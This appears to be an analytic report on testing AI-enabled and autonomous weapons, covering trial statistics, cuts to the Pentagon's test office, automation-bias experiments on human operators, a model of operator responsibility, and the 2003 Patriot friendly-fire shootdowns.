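That requires good models of the enemy, which are scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that rival states develop weapons faster than testers can build validated models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E also wants more realistic decoys, camouflage and jammers on test ranges, and a credible simulated range for autonomous systems.

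Live trials are more convincing, but there are few of them. In fiscal year 2025, testers fired the AARGM-ER, an American missile that homes on enemy radars, three times at simulated air defences, and FlightGlobal reports that only one of the tests succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, though engineers can still learn from the failures by finding out what went wrong. DOT&E does not expect the main operational test until after the missile reaches initial operational capability, which the programme plans for early in fiscal 2027.

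Combat can also supply evidence. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, and all of them guided accurately and worked as intended. DOT&E then took the bomb off its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Taken alone, 14 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 19 per cent. That may be good enough for a bomb that flies to an aim point that people have chosen, especially when earlier tests support it, but it would be poor evidence for letting a drone choose which truck to attack.

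Public error rates for military target recognition are much scarcer than reports of faster targeting. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, with AI tools for planning attacks. Warrior Maven's *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* quotes a colonel saying the experiments confirmed all their hypotheses. Cutting ten minutes to ten seconds is a large gain in speed, but an operator who receives the plan also needs to know how often such plans contain a wrong target.

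Operational testing, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, is separate from the developers' own tests. Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its directive requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Lawyers need test results for these reviews because they can't decide whether users are able to direct a drone at military objectives without knowing how often, and in what places, it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

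### What is public, and the cuts at the Pentagon's test office

States seldom publish these legal reviews, and they keep many test results secret. For instance, the public can read only a short summary of the Defense Science Board's study of Patriot, because the full report is classified. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a table showing which camouflage defeats a classifier would be very useful to an enemy. The same table would also help a foreign government decide whether to buy the weapon, or help a court determine what a commander should have known.

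The United States has been unusually open about weapons testing, largely because of the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 to assess independently, before mass production, whether weapons were ready for combat. It publishes an unclassified report every year. The armed services still do much of the testing, but DOT&E checks that the tests are adequate and gives its own view of the results.

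On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Hegseth wrote that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former officials objected in the same article that the Pentagon could lose independent oversight. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order also ended all contractor support within seven days.

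*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists 89 civilian posts in the office's divisions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a larger cut of nearly 100 posts. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop for which GAO found several causes.

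The auditors found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But according to the GAO summary, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The oversight gap was widest for programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026.

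DOT&E still published its annual report in March 2026, and said it planned to study how the workforce reductions had affected testing. On 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. POGO, a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files in mid-August, and argued that the removal appeared to break laws requiring publication. A defence official said the links were removed because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded answers by 26 August.

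The official's worry has some basis, since software can now quickly piece together many small disclosures. But it justifies withholding particular failure conditions more than it justifies withholding whole reports. The Pentagon could publish how many trials a weapon had, in what general conditions, and whether independent testers found it adequate, without revealing how to fool it. If outsiders can't see even that much, they have to trust a government's claim that its weapon is reliable, even though the same government wants to use it.

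### Testing the machine together with its operator

In the imaginary air-traffic case, the system raised 41 false alarms. A human-in-the-loop crew could reject all 41 before any shot was fired. Whether they would depends on how the crew and the machine work together, so testing the two separately can give the wrong answer.

Suppose operators mistake friendly aircraft for missiles 10 per cent of the time when they look at an ordinary mixture of radar tracks. Multiplying this rate by the number of the machine's false alarms gives about four wrong approvals, but only if the operators' mistakes are independent of the machine's. They may not be. If an aircraft is descending steeply and its identification signal has failed, the computer may mistake it for a missile, and so may a person who sees the same data on a screen. If operators approve 60 per cent of the machine's false alarms, there will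 be about 25 wrong approvals.

The display can also create errors that neither the operator nor the machine would make alone. The engineering psychologist John Hawley tested an early Patriot interface and found it so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". *Machine Failing*, which quotes his recollection, explains that the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. According to the study, the fault lies in a development process in which operators give their views only near the end, when changes are expensive. GAO has found that Pentagon test policies for most major spending still largely fail to reflect the practice of collecting user feedback throughout development.

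The American manual requires users and the system to be tested together. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected limits, whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time, and whether they have confidence in the system. A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), adds "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how well the system performs. These qualities are hard to measure. DOT&E says that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and according to the guidebook on autonomous systems, the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature. CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

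Joint testing can make some claims practical to test. To show directly that a crew and its machine attack fewer than 1 in 100,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need 300,000 trials without such an attack. They could instead measure how often the machine raises false alarms and how often operators approve them. If the machine raises no false alarm in 3,000 friendly tracks, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If operators then reject all of 300 false alarms, they probably approve fewer than 1 in 100. Together, these results support the original claim with at least 90 per cent confidence after 3,300 trials.

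A machine that makes one false alarm in 1,000 tracks would need about 300,000 tracks to produce 300 false alarms, so testers have to plant most of them. The planted ones must resemble the machine's real errors, including those that people find hardest to spot. Operators who encounter an error every few minutes during a trial may also be more alert than they would be after three quiet weeks on duty.

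### Making the evidence go further

Narrowing a claim about a weapon's reliability is often the easiest way to strengthen it. A general-purpose drone might face ten kinds of terrain, eight combinations of light and weather, five enemy methods of concealment and five patterns of civilian traffic, which makes 2,000 combinations. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each, testers would need 300 trials without a failure per combination, or 600,000 in total.

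Testers can run fewer tests by choosing a well-spread sample of combinations of conditions and estimating performance in the rest, as DOT&E recommends. This works best when performance changes gradually from one condition to the next. It is riskier for image classifiers, which may work in snow and on trucks separately but fail on trucks in snow.

Limiting the conditions in which a weapon is used avoids much of the problem. The munition in the earlier example that can't be recalled attacks one model of radar in an empty desert, for one hour at night. If that leaves four combinations to test, 1,200 clean trials would support the same claim about each of them. The munition itself is no better, but its users no longer rely on it in untested conditions.

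Limits can also change the share of alarms that are correct. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If such corridors had kept all but 400 of the 41,000 sorties away from the imaginary warning system, it would have raised 0.4 false alarms on average instead of 41. Its precision would have risen from 18 to 96 per cent, a larger gain than a tenfold improvement in the software would have produced.

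The limits also have to hold in use. Engineers can build in a monitor that stops the weapon when it detects unfamiliar conditions, but the monitor needs testing too and may miss some conditions that matter. Commanders also have good reasons to use weapons in ways they were not designed for. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, designers intended the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, but crews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out how to do it. Those crews could watch the results and adjust, whereas an autonomous weapon needs further range testing before it is used against a new kind of target.

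## How a machine's reliability changes the person overseeing it

Testing a crew and a machine together shows how they perform at the time of the test, but people change as they get used to a machine. An operator who has watched an air-defence system identify aircraft correctly for three months may check its work less carefully than in the first week. The crew may then let more of the system's errors through, even though the system is as accurate as before.

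A reliable machine can make its operator worse at catching or correcting its errors in several ways. An operator with automation bias is paying attention but accepts the machine's advice unchecked, or ignores a suspicious track because no alarm has sounded. An operator who has lost vigilance after hours without incident may not notice the advice at all. An operator who is out of practice may see that the machine is wrong and try to take over, but find that they can no longer judge a track quickly from the radar data.

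Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervising automation into skill decay and loss of situational awareness. Situational awareness is knowing what is in the area, what it means and what it will probably do next.

An airline accident illustrates the problem of fading skills. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet iced up over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The junior co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the flight computer normally overrode such dangerous inputs but did not in its emergency mode, which the crew had met only in simulations. One crash cannot show how fast skills fade, and surprise and confusing alarms also played a part. But a weapon crew could face the same difficulty if they had to identify aircraft by hand only when the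 computer failed.

Researchers have learned much more from experiments about attention and advice than about skills, probably because attention can lapse within an hour while skills take months to fade.

### Steady machines and missed failures

In a vigilance experiment reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to run a simple flight simulation. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. The computer corrected most of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and the participants had to notice and correct the rest.

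For one group, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9 depending on the participant. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, the group with the varying computer caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the computer missed, while the group with the steady computer caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up.

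People with the steady computer did about equally badly whether it caught 14 faults or 9, so the problem was its consistency, not its accuracy. Commanders want a weapon that performs the same way every day because they can plan around it, but that consistency may also lead operators to stop looking for errors.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the later journal version, covers two experiments with 40 people. The difference between computers with steady and varying reliability took about 20 minutes to appear. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability was steady. Divided attention therefore seems to be part of the cause. Most weapon operators also divide their attention, because they have to answer the radio, write reports and follow what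 other units are doing.

These sessions lasted only half an hour, much less than a real watch. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an American general, Michael Vane, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Even the better computer in the experiment missed one fault in eight, which would be a very poor record for a weapon. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could do harm even with a computer that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but they did not test one.

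### When errors are rare

Research on visual search comes closer to the case of a machine that hardly ever fails. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people often miss things that seldom appear, and later work confirmed this. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers missed 40 per cent or more of the targets in some experiments where at most one picture in ten contained a target.

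Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, described an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 test cases into the normal workload of hospital radiologists, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When they read the same cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 per cent. The effect was larger in a game whose players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent.

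Someone overseeing a weapon has to spot the machine's rare mistakes. If a target-recognition system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, its operator is looking for one error in 1,000 proposals. Breast cancer is three or four times as common as such errors among women attending screening in North America, according to figures in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

That paper also notes that people in classic vigilance experiments look for a signal that soon vanishes, whereas in screening the picture stays until the expert moves on. Approving attacks one at a time is more like screening if the operator controls the pace. Supervising a weapon that fires by itself is more like the vigilance task, because the chance to intervene disappears.

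The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no extra misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Some misses are hasty responses that people notice and correct if they have the chance, but an operator who approves a strike too quickly may not have that chance.

### Following wrong advice

The people in those experiments mostly searched without advice. Wrong advice can lower accuracy much further. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists too, though less often.

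A machine's good record seems to make people worse at overseeing it. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those whose system the researcher had deliberately made imperfect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

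Researchers had tested much of this in aviation or on small groups, and Cummings had written about automation bias in urgent decisions in 2004. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested a military task on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

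People followed a tested adviser slightly more often. Those who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. People who had got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

People with some background in AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a short introductory course on AI could make some operators more likely to trust it too much. But the advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. People who choose to learn about AI may also differ from others in other ways.

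### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

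The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Across all trials with AI advice in these rounds, including those where the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

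The cadets apparently rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4 per cent of trials compared with 45.1 per cent. But the cadets' rate may largely reflect how the researchers counted rejections. The 516 cadet trials they used are close to the total number of easier rounds in which a cadet received AI advice, so they probably include many in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice. If the rate does reflect widespread distrust, that would also be dangerous, because an operator who ignores a correct warning about an airliner can kill everyone aboard.

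The machine's supposed test record affected the cadets more than the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice from an extensively tested source as after advice from one still in testing, while civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a system that has passed its tests is sensible. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it also meant accepting more of the tested adviser's mistakes.

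Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain why the cadets did better, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives some reason for doubt, because a background in AI did not significantly predict whether a person followed wrong advice. The groups also took the test three years apart, and 293 of the 529 invited cadets did not complete it.

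### What volunteers can tell us about crews

A cadet answering a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake, is still in a very different situation from a sergeant on the sixth night of a missile alert. The test also covered only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not measure failure to act when the machine gives no warning, which matters most for human-on-the-loop control.

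Trained crews could do better than the volunteers in these experiments, because they know their equipment and have far more reason to be careful. They could also do worse, because they are tired, their superiors may expect them to keep pace with the machine, and they may have seen it work correctly thousands of times.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pools a large number of experiments, found that people recruited through online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did. Applying a percentage from an online survey to a Patriot battery would therefore be unwise. The direction of the effects is better supported, because experienced radiologists also miss rare cases and follow wrong suggestions. The most helpful evidence would be a comparable experiment on an experienced weapon crew over weeks of duty, but nobody has published one yet.

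### When a person makes a good machine less accurate

An overseer can catch a machine's errors, but can also overrule the machine when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines both effects together. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which researchers measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two combined.

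Combinations of people and AI systems did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider a small effect. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but did worse than the AI system by 0.54 when the system was better.

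Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show the difference. When identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, whereas those who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

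In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements in an earlier set of papers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, as in human-in-the-loop control. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with an AI system outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

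If a target-recognition system becomes better than its operator at telling a military truck from a civilian one, having the operator repeat the check will probably reduce the number of correct identifications. This is a serious objection to the common view that a second look by a human can only help. It applies to tasks where researchers can mark each answer right or wrong. They have no correct answers to check against when the question is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, so these experiments cannot show that a machine would judge that better than a person.

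### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

As a machine improves, its operator also has less effect on what happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure this effect. Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean causal influence, which can differ greatly from the duty a force has assigned to someone or the blame a court would give them.

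Imagine an observer who sees how the machine classifies each object and tries to predict whether the system will attack it. If the observer is always right, the operator is adding nothing. If the machine's classification is no help at all in predicting attacks, the operator is deciding everything. The model measures how much uncertainty the observer still has:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Here Y is the machine's classification, "target" or "not a target", and Z is whether the system attacks. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability *p*, its entropy is

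H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the attack that remains once the observer knows the machine's classification.

For example, suppose a machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules target and non-target classifications equally often. The system then attacks half of the objects, so H(Z) is one bit. If the operator overrules one classification in ten, H(Z | Y) is about 0.47 bits and the operator's share is 47 per cent. If the operator overrules one in 100, the share is 8 per cent, and if the operator never overrules the machine, it is zero.

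To calculate the share for a planned weapon, Douer and Meyer have to predict how often its operator would overrule it. They assume that the operator and the machine each observe a different feature of an object, such as its appearance and its radio signals, and that neither feature perfectly separates targets from other objects. Each observer's sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for targets and the average for everything else. They also assume that the operator knows how good the machine is, combines its classification with their own observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

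A simple example shows why the operator's share falls. Suppose that one object in five is a target, so the odds are 4 to 1 against, and that a mistaken attack is as bad as a missed target. The machine labels 95 per cent of real targets, and 5 per cent of other objects, as targets. When it reports a target, its report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which makes them nearly 5 to 1 in favour. The operator should refuse only if their own observation favours the opposite conclusion by more than about 5 to 1, which might happen fairly often. If the machine's figures are 99.9 and 0.1 per cent, the odds become about 250 to 1 in favour, and a blurred picture will hardly ever be strong enough evidence to outweigh them.

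In the model, the operator's share drops below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as they are, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

This operator is perfectly rational and fully informed, so neither laziness nor automation bias causes the fall. A real operator who trusts the machine more than its record justifies would have an even smaller share.

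The operator's values can make a large difference. Someone who considers a mistaken attack 50 times as bad as a missed target will attack only if the odds are better than 50 to 1. For that operator, the 95 per cent machine's report would never be enough by itself. Douer and Meyer found that when the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is less than 10 per cent, but it rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the operator's threshold for attacking differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten.

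They also found that approval before firing and veto during firing can give the same share. This is because the model leaves out time, so the operator makes the final decision on every object in both designs. A supervisor with three seconds to review six missiles would not be able to do that.

The measure does not show whether the operator's influence improves decisions. An operator who overruled one classification in ten at random would also have a share of 47 per cent. An operator who refused one attack in 1,000 would have a share of only about 1 per cent, even if every refusal saved a hospital. The model is still useful for showing when an operator's role is nominal. If a force holds an operator answerable for every strike, but the operator's calculated share of influence is 3 per cent, the force should explain what it expects the operator to do.

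### A thousand proposed attacks

An invented example shows how the machine's accuracy and the operator's habits combine. A system proposes 1,000 attacks and is right about 95 per cent of them, which leaves 50 errors. The operator catches 60 per cent of the errors but also rejects 5 per cent of the valid targets.

If every attack needs approval, the operator stops 30 of the 50 errors, lets 20 through, and rejects an average of 47.5 of the 950 valid targets. With a veto, the operator has time to review only 40 per cent of the cases, and so lets 38 errors through but rejects only 19 valid targets.

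Suppose engineers improve the system until 99.9 per cent of its proposals are right. Errors are now so rare that the operator catches only 30 per cent of them. The operator's other habits stay the same.

| | Wrong attacks carried out | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| **95 per cent right** | | |
| No operator | 50 | 0 |
| Approval | 20 | 47.5 |
| Veto reaching 40 per cent | 38 | 19 |
| **99.9 per cent right** | | |
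| No operator | 1 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.7 | 50 |
| Veto reaching 40 per cent | 0.9 | 20 |

With the 95 per cent system, requiring approval loses about 1.6 valid targets for each wrong attack it prevents. With the better system, it loses about 167. The operator's inattention accounts for only a doubling of the loss, which would still be 83 if the operator caught 60 per cent of the errors, because there would be so few errors to catch.

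Complacency does harm mainly when the machine becomes less accurate than its record. The figures above, which make the approval step look hardly worthwhile with the better machine, assume that it stays 99.9 per cent right, a rate that testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to support. Suppose the force moves to a region where farmers drive similar trucks, and the system's accuracy drops to 95 per cent without anyone noticing. It would then propose 50 wrong attacks in every 1,000. An alert operator would let 20 of them through, while one who had got used to the better performance, and still caught only 30 per cent, would let 35 through.

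The calculation also assumes that all wrong attacks are equally harmful and that all lost targets matter equally. An operator who trusts the machine more would probably also reject fewer valid targets. If the operator rejected 0.5 per cent of them instead of 5 per cent, the force would lose five targets instead of 50.

The table's largest omission comes from its definition of "valid", which means only that the machine has identified the object correctly. If an operator refuses to strike a real radar because children are playing beside it, the table counts that as a valid target lost. Because the calculation treats each attack separately, it also leaves out an operator's ability to notice that several errors have the same cause and stop the whole series.

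### Keeping overseers attentive

Armed forces mention training more often than any other remedy, and it probably helps. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", because the crew cannot tell when to step in. He thinks operators need more expertise as automation increases. The West Point results are consistent with that, but they do not show which part of the cadets' education mattered, if any did. The mammography experiment suggests that expertise offers limited protection, since even experienced radiologists made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong.

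Practising manual control is the obvious way to preserve skills. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people alternated between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and showed no lasting loss when they took over again. This is only mildly encouraging, because ten minutes is too short for skills to fade. A crew would need regular manual exercises over months, and somebody would have to test whether the exercises still worked.

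Showing the operator how certain the machine is has had disappointing results. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. The 2026 analysis did find that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, though this was a correlation across very different experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Displays worked best when they made people check the output for themselves.

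A force could also plant false targets in the operator's queue as test cases and tell the operator afterwards whether they caught them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Having two people search together or forcing people to slow down did not help. The bursts also made people report targets that weren't there. A weapon operator, whose task is to find the machine's errors, would therefore reject more valid attacks. Planted cases also seem to help mainly with the kind of target that people practise on. If testers plant only civilian lorries, the operator may get better at spotting lorries and still miss an ambulance. The software would have to prevent an approved test case from leading to a real shot.

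The case for giving the operator independent information is stronger, because in Douer and Meyer's model an operator has a significant share of the responsibility only by contributing something the machine lacks. The operator in the earlier example who approved 100 attacks from map positions had nothing to check the machine against, but live video from another drone might have shown a red cross on a vehicle's roof. Video takes time to watch and needs a working radio link, so it suits a strike on a truck better than the defence of a ship.

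A force can go further and assign the operator a different task from the machine's. In an attack on a vehicle, the software could identify the type of vehicle while the operator looked for people nearby and judged whether the strike was worth the risk to them. The operator would then have something to do on every attack, including the 999 in 1,000 where the machine had identified the vehicle correctly. Three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task.

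## Supervised air defence in combat: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested dozens of Patriot crews over weeks of real duty, which no laboratory experiment has done. American batteries engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in which three airmen died.

### How a battery identifies and engages a target

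A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two people watch the screens. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks mainly by how it flies. Ballistic missiles fall along a steep arc, while anti-radiation missiles home in on a radar's signal and so head straight for the battery. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. It treats a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment will not reply either.

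Patriot's operators are in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode, and in both they can abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers took the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded skies, where it has far more chances to mistake one object for another. In automatic mode, the crew also have few points at which they can influence the computer's actions.

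The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But they used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2003 the operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board, and the Army trained operators to trust the software.

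### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for such a missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

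The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its users, puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew would have had time to wait for this only if they had closer to a minute.

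The crew also had very little information about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it was in automatic mode.

The battery's mode is unclear. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests they approved the shot, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the crew followed their rules. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

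### The F-16, 25 March

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. The battery never fired, and the public accounts do not record what its crew saw on their screens or which mode they were using.

The incident therefore reveals little about how Patriot crews decided to shoot, but it shows that a battery that often mistakes friends for enemies can put itself in danger without launching anything. Pilots had come to expect Patriot crews to target them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an F-16 pilot as saying afterwards, "Those guys were locking us up on a regular basis." The pilot added that there was now one radar fewer to target them.

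### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This in effect added an approval step to a human-on-the-loop weapon.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected the same object and judged it to be the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

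There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent evidence, because having several radars helped create the false track and then made it more believable.

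The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found the F/A-18 instead, and the strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. White had seen two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they arrived in less than ten seconds, so nobody had more time than that to abort them.

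Other accounts describe the human decision differently. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the order was to "launch status", and soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining it. Brookings cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses in which an operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". Hawley's version is the most detailed and fits the official wording about launch status, but it is not certain. If it is right, nobody decided to attack, because an order to get ready had the same effect as approval to fire.

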